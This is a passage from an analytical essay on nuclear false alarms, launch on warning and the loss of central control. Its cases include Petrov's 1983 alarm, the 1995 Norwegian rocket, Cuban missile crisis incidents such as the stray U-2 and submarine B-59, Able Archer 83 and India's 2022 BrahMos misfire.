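Training data also caused a false alarm in the Soviet system. On 13 January 1978, during a demonstration for a visiting senior Communist Party official, the commander of a warning radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command post, including that of the General Staff. Officers at the command center of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Podvig describes a similar mistake in March 1979, when the system processed the path of an American missile, meant for calibration, as real. Neither alarm led anyone to start the retaliation procedure.

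On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer signalled that a Soviet satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. A few minutes later it signalled several more, triggering a "missile attack" warning. The crew at the satellites' command center, south of Moscow, found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not confirm the launches from the satellite's picture. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. By his account, he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Americans would not begin a war with so few missiles and that the new system was not yet reliable. A commission reportedly found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is sunlight reflected from clouds.

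Podvig describes a chain of command in which Petrov's center reported to the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the launch procedure. Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in a fact sheet that he would have recommended a launch if he had followed procedure, and that the outcome could have been very different with another officer on duty. Elsewhere in the fact sheet, it writes only that procedure would have led him to report an attack, which fits better with the chain of command Podvig describes.

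Podvig thinks the generals would probably have rejected the alarm anyway. It appears to have reached the General Staff automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment, and accounts of the system's history suggest that alarms arrived there fairly regularly. He finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was prepared to believe this one. If the leaders had believed it, they would at most have issued the preliminary command, which did not order a launch.

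The evidence that the military nearly launched is the tension of autumn 1983, Petrov's testimony and the unusual attention the alarm received afterwards, including a report to the defence minister. These facts show that the military took the failure seriously, but not that it came close to launching. Podvig's case seems stronger, although it relies partly on the absence of evidence in a fragmentary record. If Petrov had vouched for the alarm, the generals would have had a warning that an officer had checked and endorsed, and nobody knows how they would have reacted.

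The 1995 alarm began on 25 January, when scientists at Andøya in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before. The radar detected the rocket, the warning system apparently generated an alarm, and word of the launch seems to have reached a command center in Moscow.

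According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Russian forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and retrieved launch codes. Russian leaders then called off the alarm because their satellites showed no launches from American missile fields. The main evidence that Yeltsin activated the briefcase is his own statement the next day that he had used it to talk to his military commanders.

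Podvig doubts him. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later, but it is fairly thin because it comes from a private message by Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command. Early Russian reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase during the event, and no account suggests that he issued the preliminary command.

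Podvig attributes the safe outcomes partly to the poor quality of Soviet equipment. Operators knew that their sensors and computers often failed, so they tended to treat a strange signal as another malfunction. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. Such distrust protects against false alarms, but it might also lead officers to ignore a genuine warning or order, which would be a failure of the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

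### What an alarm is worth

Officers have good reason to suspect an alarm in quiet times, even if it comes from an excellent sensor. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows why. Let *p* be the probability of an attack in some interval before anyone looks at the sensor, *d* the probability that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the probability that it gives an alarm when there is no attack. Then

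P(attack, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the interval is one hour, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.0001, so that the sensor gives a false alarm about once every 14 months. Suppose also that in quiet times the chance of an attack in any hour is one in ten million. Over ten billion such hours, the sensor would detect 950 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. Only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms would therefore indicate a real attack.

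Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack in any given hour to one in a thousand. In a million such hours there would be 1,000 attacks, and the same sensor would give 950 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Each alarm would then have about a 90 per cent chance of being correct.

The table shows how these figures change if a second sensor is added that also detects 95 per cent of attacks and whose errors, except in the last row, are independent of the first sensor's.

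| What the sensors show (illustrative figures) | Probability of attack in quiet times | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second sensor | 0.1% | 90% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.005% | 32% |
| Both give an alarm | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Both give an alarm, but the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | 0.9% | 99% |

If a second sensor detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of twenty, because the sensor would miss a real attack only one time in twenty. In quiet times this is enough to dismiss the warning. In a crisis the chance of an attack would still be about one in three, and leaders would find it hard either to dismiss the warning or to act on it. A third, independent sensor that also detected nothing would reduce the chance to about 2 per cent.

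The last row shows that agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack when they share a weakness. In quiet times, the probability of an attack is then less than 1 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the sensors are independent. In November 1979 several command posts saw the same apparent attack, but NORAD's computers had supplied the picture to all of them, so their agreement added almost no evidence. In June 1980 the faulty chip sent different numbers to different posts, and the disagreement helped to expose the error.

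Nobody can measure the chance of an attack in a given hour, so officers rely on judgement, as Petrov did when he considered whether a surprise attack was plausible. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, for example if operators rush untested equipment into service. If the chance of a false alarm, *f*, rose tenfold to 0.001, the probability that a single alarm during a crisis was real would fall from 90 per cent to about 49 per cent.

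The lack of a detection is also informative only if the sensor has had time to detect a missile. In the first minutes after a reported distant launch, a ground radar shows nothing whether or not the launch is real, so leaders who want radar evidence have to wait for it.

### How launch on warning shortens the decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, and the northern radars about 15. Sending the order and launching the missiles would take about three minutes. If the president waited for the radars, that would leave roughly 12 minutes for officers to assess the data, reach the president and explain the options, and for the president to decide.

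Missiles from submarines near the coast would leave far less time to decide. A system the United States built in the 1960s to detect them gave three to seven minutes' warning. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine missile, and the Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

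Launch on warning creates this deadline, because the missiles must leave before the enemy's arrive. If leaders have decided to ride out an attack, they learn that an alarm was false when the predicted time of impact passes and nothing explodes. In 1978, waiting seven more minutes would have shown that the alarm was false. Blair argued that American safeguards weakened after planners adopted a launch-under-attack option in the late 1970s, because a launch no longer had to wait for firm confirmation.

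Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their radars were on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late, and American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos. In the early 1980s they prepared to fire while an attack was still under way, but expected to wait for the first explosions and therefore accepted heavy losses. The assumption in one Soviet document was that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

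Russian doctrine now explicitly mentions launch on warning. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government widened this to "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes aircraft and cruise missiles and does not explicitly require that the attack be nuclear. Podvig suspects the authorities wrote these passages partly to make an attacker uncertain. He believes the basic procedure has probably stayed the same, because Moscow's earlier reasons for waiting still apply. If Russia did adopt launch on warning in practice, false alarms would become more dangerous.

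### A strike that leaders can cancel

Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, has proposed a way to ease the deadline without giving up the ability to launch at once. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the US president launches immediately. Planners want the president to launch against a real attack and hold back during a false alarm. The two disasters are failing to answer a real attack because of doubt and launching on a false alarm. Winnefeld thinks both disasters are more likely than people suppose, because presidents believe they must launch immediately or do nothing.

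He proposes a third choice, which he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a strike by submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles, to begin a few hours later. If no warheads arrived, the command system would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the strike would go ahead. A president who survived could also change the targets once the enemy's intentions were clearer.

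One objection is that bombers already provide this option, since crews can turn back. Winnefeld replies that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or receive their orders. Another objection is that a delayed strike would make land-based missiles unnecessary, because most would be destroyed before it began. Winnefeld would keep the missiles as insurance against a technical failure in the other weapons, and for cases in which the president is certain and wants to launch at once.

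Supporters of land-based missiles dispute the need for reform more generally. An article on the defence website Warrior Maven cites Hart and Goldwater's report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. This is a fair reply to the more dramatic accounts of 1979 and 1980, but those alarms came when officers had little reason to expect an attack. The Bayes example shows how much harder the same reports would be to dismiss in a crisis.

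Winnefeld's plan also has weaknesses. A president convinced by a false warning could still launch immediately. A delayed order would take effect unless someone cancelled it, the reverse of the rule for SAC's bombers in the 1950s. The cancellation would have to reach submarines, the hardest forces to contact. Winnefeld considers the remaining risk tiny because a false warning and a launch order would have to coincide with the loss of either the president or the whole command system. That reasoning holds only if the events are unrelated, but a cyberattack, which he lists as a possible source of false warnings, might also cut the links the president would need to cancel the strike.

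## Routine operations that continue during a crisis

Missile tests, patrols and exercises that commanders approved weeks earlier go ahead unless someone cancels them, as Winnefeld's delayed strike would. If a crisis has begun in the meantime, an opponent watching for signs of attack may mistake one of these routine operations for part of a plan. A missile test can follow orders even though nobody in charge chose to launch a missile that morning.

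### Choosing among existing routines

The best-known explanation of how routine operations continue during a crisis is the organisational-process model, which the political scientist Graham Allison applied to the Cuban missile crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In this model, a government's actions are the output of large organisations following standard procedures. Most writers on foreign policy had treated a government as a single rational person who picks the best means to an end.

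An air force has to coordinate thousands of people, so it drills them in fixed procedures and combines these into programmes, such as dispersing bombers or testing a missile. In a crisis, a president can choose among the programmes the forces have already rehearsed and adjust some details, but he cannot invent new ones in a few days. He also cannot inspect everything else the organisations are doing, because there is too much of it and most is never reported to him. Allison concluded that the best prediction is usually that an organisation's behaviour will change only slightly from one day to the next.

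In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) praise Allison's work on bureaucratic routines as pioneering but reject his assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. They point out that chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet nobody could play through all the possible games. They also give a formula that multiplies *x* by 1 − *x* and then by 3.7 to get the next value of *x*. Starting from 0.4, it produces 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and never settles down, although it involves no randomness.

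Their correction makes the leader's problem worse, because even a president who had read every procedure in force would not know what they would produce together. A hundred routines form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might look harmless on paper but alarm someone watching from abroad.

### The crisis of October 1962

In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, hoping to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. Fidel Castro accepted them because he feared another invasion backed by the United States. The dates below come mainly from the sociologist Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), and the alert levels also draw on Wright's *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015). American forces measured their readiness on a scale of "defence conditions" from DEFCON 5 in peacetime to DEFCON 1 for war.

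| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites in Cuba |
| 16 October | Kennedy learns of the missiles and gathers a group of advisers, the ExComm |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces a naval "quarantine" of Cuba, and American forces go to DEFCON 3 |
| 24 October | SAC goes to DEFCON 2 |
| 26 October | Khrushchev offers to withdraw the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba |
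| 27 October | Moscow also demands the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and Soviet troops shoot down a U-2 over Cuba |
| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to dismantle the sites, and Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey stays secret |

Civilian leaders focused their attention on controlling the forces around Cuba, where they expected trouble. Pentagon notes and diaries published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe top officials working around the clock to keep military operations from setting off a clash by mistake. Kennedy wanted Steakley, an officer concerned with reconnaissance missions, always to be within three rings of a telephone.

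### A test missile and an air-sampling flight

At DEFCON 3 the air force began fitting nuclear warheads to missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which it normally used for tests. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019), which draws largely on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reports that nine missiles had warheads by 30 October. One Atlas intercontinental missile was already set up for a test flight planned for the week of the launch, and the base kept it for the test. Its crew launched it towards the Kwajalein test range in the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October. Nobody in Washington had given a further order, and the leaders there did not know about the launch.

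The base's reason for going ahead with the test is unknown. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Michael Krepon suggests that the commander may not have seen the connection with the crisis, or may have wanted to send the Kremlin a message. The first explanation is sufficient because the test had already been approved, and Krepon has no evidence for the second.

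Toton and Scouras call the launch a high-risk close call. A Soviet observer near the base might have noticed crews arming the surrounding missiles and then seen a missile take off in the dark. Each activity followed a sensible rule, but together they looked like the start of an attack. Nobody has shown that Moscow learned of the launch. The Soviet Union had no warning satellites in 1962, and an agent's report would probably have arrived after the missile had come down, so an immediate Soviet counter-launch seems unlikely. A late report might have done more harm by persuading Soviet leaders, who already expected an invasion of Cuba, that Kennedy was preparing for general war.

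The stray U-2 is better documented. Both countries were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that October, and the United States sent U-2s to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from the Soviet tests. Nobody stopped the flights when the crisis began. Captain Charles Maultsby left Alaska at midnight local time on 27 October for a return flight of eight hours. The northern lights kept him from fixing his position by the stars, and at about noon in Washington, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace. (Wright dates the flight to 26 October, but the charts and memos that the National Security Archive (2008) describes establish the later date.)

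Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept Maultsby. The US Air Force could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air defence communications, but could not tell him what it knew because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel as he left Soviet airspace, glided for nearly an hour and landed on the western tip of Alaska.

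Two American F-102 fighters had taken off to protect him. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, ground crews had replaced the squadron's conventional missiles with nuclear ones when the squadron went to DEFCON 3. Wright writes that the same alert level let the pilots decide for themselves whether to fire. One part of the air force had changed its procedures for the crisis while another was still flying its peacetime schedule. An error on the peacetime flight then brought Soviet fighters close to American pilots who were armed with nuclear weapons and authorized to use them.

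Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, heard of the flight at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had entered Soviet airspace. He telephoned the president four minutes later. Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, had not known of the mission until SAC's headquarters called to ask what he was doing with a plane over Russia. By then a second U-2 was flying to the Pole on another sampling mission. McNamara recalled it and cancelled the rest.

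The next day Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have mistaken the intruder "for a nuclear bomber, which might push us to a fateful step". Kennedy said, "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Glaeser thinks Kennedy misplaced the fault, because Maultsby had followed his orders. In Glaeser's view, any large organisation will have some standing arrangement, like the scheduled sampling flights, that provokes an unexpected reaction when circumstances change. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser, has speculated that officers deliberately left the flight in place to provoke a war. Des Portes's surprise and the fact that such flights had gone on all month count against this.

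A routine software check helped cause a false missile warning on 28 October. Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida, and a second look at the data seemed to confirm it. Wright explains that someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite rose over the horizon where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. The test went ahead, but the crisis had left the office that should have told the operators about the satellite busy with other work, and the radars that could have checked the report were not running. NORAD recognised the mistake when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

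### From the barracks to the field

Glaeser's larger argument is about units that do change their routines when they deploy. Soldiers act on what they take an order to mean, and in his account that understanding lasts only while something keeps confirming it. In barracks, most of the confirmation comes from the official chain of command. Soldiers there follow regulations, communicate over reliable channels and think about promotion.

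Once a unit is in the field facing an enemy, its soldiers hear more from nearby officers and comrades than from distant headquarters. They worry about surviving and about getting the job done as people on the spot understand it. Their formal orders may not have changed, but they now give more weight to other people's opinions and interpret the orders in light of immediate danger. Glaeser's clearest case is the Soviet air defence unit in Cuba that shot down a U-2 without its commander's permission.

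Each leader knew his own forces were becoming harder to control but assumed the other side's were still doing exactly what their government wanted. Kennedy's advisers took the shooting as Khrushchev's answer to their negotiations, and Khrushchev could have taken Maultsby's flight as reconnaissance for a bombing raid. Acts that neither leader had ordered could therefore escalate the crisis.

The argument explains the troops in Cuba better than it explains Vandenberg or the polar flights. The crews in those two cases were thousands of miles from the enemy, and the problem was that their work had hardly changed. Glaeser treats both kinds of event as one loss of central control, but leaders would need different remedies for them. Better communications and clearer orders might restrain frightened troops in the field, but when a unit is carrying on its normal work, someone needs to remember that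 it is there.

The US Department of Defense saw no such failure, and its own assessment of the crisis, quoted by Toton and Scouras, praised "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". An official air force study called that service's response "outstanding". An extract from the defence secretary's annual report for 1962, published in the Navy Department Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, presents the crisis as proof of the value of ready and flexible forces.

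This praise is largely fair as a judgement of positive control. SAC raised its airborne alert from 12 flights a day to 66, and the army and navy prepared a large invasion within days. The assessments are much less useful for judging negative control. *Cuban Missile Crisis, Revisited* (Rhodes, 2013) describes a 20-page department report with sections on the quarantine, contingency planning, logistics, civil defence and reserve forces. None of those headings covers a scheduled missile test in California or a scientific flight to the Pole. The official history of Maultsby's unit records his flight as "100 per cent successful". It may have been successful as an air-sampling mission, but the record shows how an organisation can honestly judge a routine operation by its original purpose and miss what it nearly caused.

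### The bomber that watched a radar

SAC's airborne alert began before the missile crisis and continued for years after it. On 23 August 1962, a B-52 crew on airborne alert made a navigational error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course. The bomber, which carried at least three thermonuclear weapons, was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground controller noticed the error. Toton and Scouras discuss the incident among the close calls of the missile crisis, although it happened on a routine patrol two months earlier. In October SAC was flying more than five times as many patrols.

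One of the patrol areas was near Thule in Greenland, the site of the warning radar that had mistaken the moon for missiles in 1960. If the radar went silent, SAC needed to know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet missile had destroyed the base. A bomber circling overhead could report which had happened, so the patrol was a safeguard against false alarms.

On 21 January 1968 the B-52 on this patrol caught fire. Its crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

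Sagan examined what could have happened if the bomber had crashed into the base itself. The radar would have stopped transmitting, and communications might have failed. SAC would then have called the bomber to find out why and received no answer. The safeguard worked only if the radar and the aircraft did not fail together, but a single crash could destroy both, a common-mode failure. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, detectors near the base would have reported it. Officers in Nebraska would then have had no signal from the radar, no answer from the bomber and a report of a nuclear explosion, which is what they expected at the start of a Soviet surprise attack.

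Good bomb design made the worst version of this sequence unlikely, and officers could still have consulted other warning sites. But the danger was unnecessary, since an unarmed aircraft could have monitored the radar just as well. SAC used an armed bomber because its programme already kept armed bombers in the air, much as Allison's model would predict.

### Able Archer 83

Military exercises are routine operations that deliberately imitate war. Each autumn, NATO staffs practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the November 1983 exercise, Able Archer 83, officers at headquarters exchanged messages about imaginary attacks and imaginary requests to use nuclear weapons. That year they used a new message format and simulated a rise through all the alert levels. The exercise took place about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, when relations between Washington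 and Moscow were very bad.

The evidence that the Soviets were seriously alarmed comes from a spy and from military intelligence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its stations abroad an urgent message about a supposed alert at American bases. American intelligence noticed that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had raised their readiness. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the White House, concluded that the Soviet fear had probably been genuine and that the United States had run a grave risk without knowing it. The board thought it fortunate that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, had advised against raising the American alert in response.

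Other analysts think the scare is largely a myth. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using Warsaw Pact records, that Soviet and allied intelligence services knew the exercise well from earlier years and recognised it as an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the General Staff in 1983, later said he did not remember the exercise.

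These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commander who thinks an attack improbable may still sensibly raise the readiness of some aircraft during a rival's nuclear exercise, so this precaution does not prove that the leadership expected an attack. The evidence for local precautions is much stronger than the evidence for fear in the Politburo. But even precautions could have been dangerous. If Perroots had advised an alert, each side would have been reacting to the other's reaction, while the exercise that started the cycle continued on a schedule set months earlier.

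### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos cruise missile took off from an Indian air force base, crossed the border at supersonic speed and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, but India said nothing in public until 11 March, when its defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

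In August the Indian air force gave a different explanation. A court of inquiry had found that three officers caused the launch by departing from standard operating procedures. The government dismissed all three. One challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that his training had covered maintenance rather than operations.

The government first blamed the equipment and later the officers. Both explanations might be true if the officers' mistake allowed a fault to have its effect, but the government has not published the inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell. The cause matters for preventing another launch because new parts could fix a malfunction but not disobedience or carelessness, which call for discipline and training. Neither account explains why a departure from procedure during maintenance could launch a missile. Dismissing the officers may have been justified, but it would leave that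 design weakness in place.

Pakistan showed restraint, and the two countries were not in an acute crisis that day. But both have nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers could not have known from the missile's track alone that it was unarmed or unintended.

### Stand-down lists and advance notice

Leaders can prepare for the problem by keeping a stand-down list of the tests, exercises and flights that will stop when forces reach a given alert level. McNamara in effect began one on 27 October 1962, after the first accident showed him what to include. Kennedy's administration went further and temporarily grounded all U-2s. If a list were drawn up in advance, the president would not have to remember what to stop. Bendor and Hammond argue that an organisation can process far more information than any one of its leaders, so a staff could search for every activity that involves launching a missile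 or flying near a rival's border.

Such a list would have included the Atlas test and probably the polar flights. It would be less useful for a routine that also protects against error. Grounding the bomber at Thule in a crisis would have removed the means to check on a silent radar just when a false alarm was most dangerous. A sudden halt can also look ominous, since a country about to attack might well cancel its tests and recall its aircraft.

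Notification agreements instead aim to keep the other side from misinterpreting a routine operation. Since 1988 an agreement has required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to announce launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned launch and impact areas. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests. That agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, and no government can announce a launch it does not know is coming. A notice also has to reach the early-warning operators, and Norway's probably did not in 1995. Notice of an exercise does little to reassure an opponent who fears that the exercise is a cover for an attack.

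Under a stricter approach, listed activities would lapse at a high alert level unless a senior official renewed them, so someone in charge would have chosen each one that continued. However, busy officials would have to renew the useful routines in the first hours of a crisis, and might forget one that the warning system depends on. Glaeser accepts that better organisation and technology can reduce the loss of control, but he thinks complete control would require people who behave like automatons. He adds that handing more of the work to AI moves in that direction and makes the system depend on algorithms derived from past experience. He concludes that the only full remedy is to abolish nuclear weapons, starting with the short-range ones that are hardest to control from the centre.

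## Subordinates who err, improvise or refuse

Glaeser's automatons would carry out a false order as faithfully as a genuine one, so perfect obedience would not give leaders perfect control. Real subordinates depart from their leaders' wishes in several ways. They make mistakes while carrying out orders. They improvise, acting without orders because they think their superiors would approve. They disobey, knowingly doing something other than what their superiors want. They also refuse orders that seem wrong, usually because they doubt that anyone meant to give them. Any of these can raise or lower the danger.

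### Mistakes in carrying out an order

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52, which was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six still had nuclear ones. The bomber sat at Minot overnight, flew to Barksdale the next morning and sat there for hours before anyone noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the weapons knew they had left storage.

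Everyone who handled the missiles thought the transfer was routine. Several people were supposed to check the warheads, but a person who assumes that someone else has already checked will look less carefully, and that one assumption can disable a series of safeguards. The mistake exposed the warheads to theft or a crash, but it did not bring anyone close to firing one, because the crew did not know it had any.

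A mistake during a crisis can do more harm. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) retells a case from Scott Sagan's research. On 25 October 1962, a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At a base in Wisconsin, the bell that meant war had begun rang by mistake. The pilots responded correctly to that signal, starting their engines and heading down the runway. They stayed on the ground only because an officer quickly improvised and drove out in front of them.

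### The U-2 over Cuba

The officers who shot down an American U-2 over Cuba on 27 October 1962 were also improvising. Glaeser recounts that the commander of the Soviet forces there had told his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation. He then fell ill, and his deputies could not reach him when the aircraft appeared. They had hardly slept because they expected an American invasion, and they had learned in training that bombers usually follow a reconnaissance plane. They ordered the launch, and the missile killed the pilot.

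The deputies disobeyed the letter of a standing order that covered exactly this situation, but they seem to have believed they were doing what their commander would have wanted. His order did not specify who could give confirmation if he was unavailable. Eisenhower had dealt with a similar gap through predelegation, whereas the Soviet deputies filled this one themselves.

After the shooting, Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb at least the missile site that had fired, but he decided to let the matter go. An attack on the island would have been more dangerous than the advisers knew, because the Soviet force there had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. According to Katzenstein, the local commander rather than Moscow controlled them for several days at the height of the crisis.

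McNamara learned of these weapons at a conference in Havana in 1992, where he also learned that there had been 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba rather than 10,000. He put the probability that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 per cent. No calculation supports that figure, but he was right to worry. The officers in Cuba had just shown that they would act alone if they could not reach their commander, and heavy bombing would have cut many more of them off from their superiors.

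### How a local act becomes a signal

Kennedy's advisers assumed that Khrushchev had ordered the shooting. Glaeser finds that both sides mistook their opponent's local acts for decisions from the top.

Suppose an officer fires without orders. The other government takes this as a deliberate attack and strikes back. The officer's own government never ordered the shot, so it sees that strike as unprovoked and has a reason to retaliate.

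Under Bayes' rule, how a leader should interpret an attack depends heavily on how disciplined he thinks the other side's forces are. Suppose that before the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy saw a 10 per cent chance that Khrushchev had decided to escalate, and an 80 per cent chance that such a decision would lead to the loss of a U-2 that day. If he believed that Soviet officers without orders to escalate would shoot one down only one time in a hundred, the news should have raised his estimate that Khrushchev had decided to escalate to about 90 per cent. If he believed that such officers, tired and expecting an invasion, would do so one time in five, his estimate should have risen only to about 31 per cent.

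A leader is less likely to mistake a subordinate's act for a government's decision if he asks how well he controls his own forces. Kennedy had fresh evidence of this problem, since on the day a U-2 was shot down over Cuba he learned that another had strayed over the Soviet Union. But a leader can also be too quick to excuse the other side. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a disobedient officer, and an opponent who always accepted that explanation would invite more attacks. A single shot is weak evidence that a government ordered an attack, but simultaneous attacks in several places would be hard to explain otherwise.

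### Submarine B-59

That evening, American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface north-east of Cuba. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left northern Russia on 1 October, each carrying a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead. The American commanders at the scene did not know about the nuclear torpedoes (Drent 2003, *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*). Valentin Savitsky commanded B-59, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board.

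On 24 October the US Navy tried to make its signals clear by setting out a procedure. Its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine should then surface heading east. The State Department passed this to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the Soviet commanders said in later interviews that it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive. The British magazine Peace News writes that B-59 did receive the message, but the commanders are better placed to know. Captain John Peterson, who took part in the hunt, later accepted that the charges might have sounded very different inside a submarine. American crews could therefore follow their instructions and still make the submariners think they were under attack.

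B-59's batteries were nearly empty, the temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting. Savitsky could not contact Moscow. The witnesses disagree about what he did next.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Head of the radio intercept group on B-59 | While submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface |
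| Vasili Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | After the boat surfaced, an aircraft's searchlights blinded Savitsky as it fired close by. He could have ordered a dive in the belief that he was under attack, but soon saw that he was not |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commander of another submarine | After the boat surfaced, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer blocked the ladder and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
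| Anatoly Leonenko | Torpedo officer on B-59 | Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied twice, first underwater and then after surfacing |

In the most dramatic account, the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov quotes Savitsky as shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In Leonenko's version, which Peace News takes from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky went down to the control room and had the weapon prepared for firing at the destroyer Cony. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw the Cony signalling an apology by lamp and shouted down to stop.

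None of these accounts is fully reliable. As the National Security Archive noted in 2022, Orlov, Ketov and Leonenko did not see the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he wanted to protect the navy's reputation. In his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he claimed no credit for himself and attacked the newspaper that had broken the story. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. The Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, though the omission would also fit a less serious event. American ships' logs confirm the practice charges and the surfacing but do not record what anyone said on board. Drent adds that the submariners' stories were forty years old and contain some far-fetched elements.

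Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. Men who served on the boat say he did, and Arkhipov, who had strong reasons to deny it, came close to admitting that it could have happened. It is much less certain that anyone began to carry out the order.

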